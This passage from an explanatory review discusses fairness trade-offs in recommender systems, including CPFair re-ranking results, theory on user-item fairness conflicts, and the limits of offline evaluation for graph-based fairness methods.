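*CPFair* (Naghiaei, Rahmani and Deldjoo, 2022) measures fairness to both users and items. It re-ranks the recommendation lists produced by four non-graph models, adding a bonus for the less active 95 per cent of users, for the less popular 80 per cent of items, or for both. The table averages the published results over the four models. The user gap is the difference in NDCG between active and less active users, divided by the sum of the two groups' scores. The item gap is the popular items' share of recommendations minus the other items' share.

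| Re-ranking | Epinion NDCG | User gap | Item gap | Gowalla NDCG | User gap | Item gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.380 | 0.840 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 0.458 |
| For users | 0.037 | 0.344 | 0.838 | 0.056 | 0.167 | 0.455 |
| For items | 0.036 | 0.388 | 0.714 | 0.051 | 0.227 | 0.275 |
| For both | 0.036 | 0.353 | 0.711 | 0.054 | 0.155 | 0.269 |

Re-ranking for items alone widened the user gap slightly. Re-ranking for users alone hardly affected items, and doing both kept most or all of each benefit. Naghiaei and colleagues write that user-side re-ranking created a huge bias against suppliers on average over eight datasets, but that bias doesn't appear in these two datasets.

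The conflict may be small because of how the groups were defined. Only 5 per cent of users count as active, so making their lists slightly worse has little effect overall. In a follow-up, *A Personalized Framework for Consumer and Producer Group Fairness Optimization in Recommender Systems*, Rahmani, Naghiaei and Deldjoo (2024) also grouped users by whether they prefer mainstream items, and found that the size of the improvement depended on how the groups were defined.

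Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, explain when fairness to items should conflict with the interests of users. Suppose a service recommends one of two films to each user, and everyone values the first at 0.9 and the second at 0.1. Treating the films equally means showing each to half the users, so users get an average value of 0.5, or 56 per cent of the 0.9 they could have had. If half the users have the opposite taste, the service can show everyone their favourite and still treat the films equally, so fairness to items leaves users no worse off. The action and drama lists at the start of this section are an example of this second case, so making men's and women's lists more alike could create a conflict with fairness to providers.

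Greenwood and colleagues proved that, when two types of user have opposite tastes, the worst-off user's loss from guarantees to items grows as one type becomes more dominant. They tested this on a prototype that recommended computer science papers to researchers, using text similarity as a proxy for interest. The worst-off user lost little until the guarantee to the worst-off paper passed about 90 per cent of its possible maximum, after which the loss rose steeply. The loss was larger among researchers with similar interests.

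They also identified a risk for new users. A system that knows nothing about a new user may assume average tastes, which look weaker than anyone's real ones. Giving that user the unpopular items then seems to do the least harm. In theory, this can make a new user's recommendations almost worthless. In the prototype, recommendations for new users were already so poor that fairness to papers made no difference on average.

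Neither study used a graph model or compared men with women. The results of Malitesta and colleagues allow a rough check for gender. Across their eleven recommenders, models that recommended a larger share of long-tail items tended to have smaller gender gaps in NDCG (the correlation is −0.71 on MovieLens and −0.62 in Tokyo). Eleven models can't establish a cause, but there is no sign of a conflict between recommending long-tail items and narrowing the gender gap. Reweighting edges by popularity might therefore help women as well as providers.

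### Small groups and broad categories

The datasets limit what these comparisons can show. The Tokyo data contain 7,240 users, of whom about 880 (12.1 per cent) are women. If individual NDCG scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, which is plausible for an average near 0.1, the standard error of the gender gap is about 0.5 points on the scale used above. Ten of the eleven recommenders had smaller gaps than that, so their order in Tokyo could be largely due to chance, although comparisons between models on the same users are somewhat more precise than this calculation suggests.

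The 2024 study of edge addition had five datasets, but only two recorded both age and gender. Boratto and colleagues split users into two groups at age 33. A two-way split can hide large differences. If people in their twenties and sixties have an NDCG of 0.1, and people in their early thirties and forties have 0.2, the younger and older groups can have the same average. The gap between the groups would then be zero, even though half the users get lists only half as good.

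Boratto and colleagues also required at least 20 interactions per user on four of the datasets, and Malitesta and colleagues did the same on both of theirs. This removes the users with the least data, who may well get the worst recommendations. If women are more likely than men to be light users, the filter could hide part of the gender gap before any model is trained.

Studies also split the data differently. Naghiaei and colleagues chose test interactions at random, so a model could learn from a user's later choices to predict earlier ones. The edge-addition studies held back each user's most recent interactions, which is more realistic. But users are active at different times, so the training data can still include one user's choices from long after another's test period. Gaps can also change between the validation and test sets, which may explain some of edge addition's failures on Foursquare.

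A common test procedure removes some of these problems. Boratto and colleagues ran existing user-fairness methods on the same two datasets with the same measures. Only one, a re-ranking method, substantially reduced unfairness for every dataset and grouping, and none did under the papers' original procedures. Resampling had the best balance of fairness and accuracy, but neither resampling nor the re-ranking method worked reliably on models it wasn't designed for.

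### Recorded choices and live users

The edge-editing results discussed so far come from recorded data, which can't show how someone would have responded to different recommendations. Suppose an added edge leads a service to recommend *Alien* to a woman who has never come across it and would love it. She has no recorded interaction with *Alien*, so the test counts the recommendation as a failure. Methods score well in offline tests by predicting what people found under the old system, so these tests may undervalue methods meant to correct that system's omissions.

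The evaluation can also overstate a recommendation's value, because a film that a woman eventually found by herself counts as a success even if recommending it added nothing. If editing the graph makes men's lists worse, some men may use the service less, which leaves fewer interactions for everyone's recommendations. Each new choice becomes an edge, so a small change in the lists could grow or fade when the service next trains its model.

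Testing this on a live service would take some care because users share one graph. If a service added edges only for a random half of its women, message passing would carry the effects to the other half and to men. The service could instead keep two copies of the graph, edit one, and randomly assign each user to receive recommendations from one of them. It would then have to add each group's new interactions only to that group's copy, or the difference between the copies would gradually disappear.
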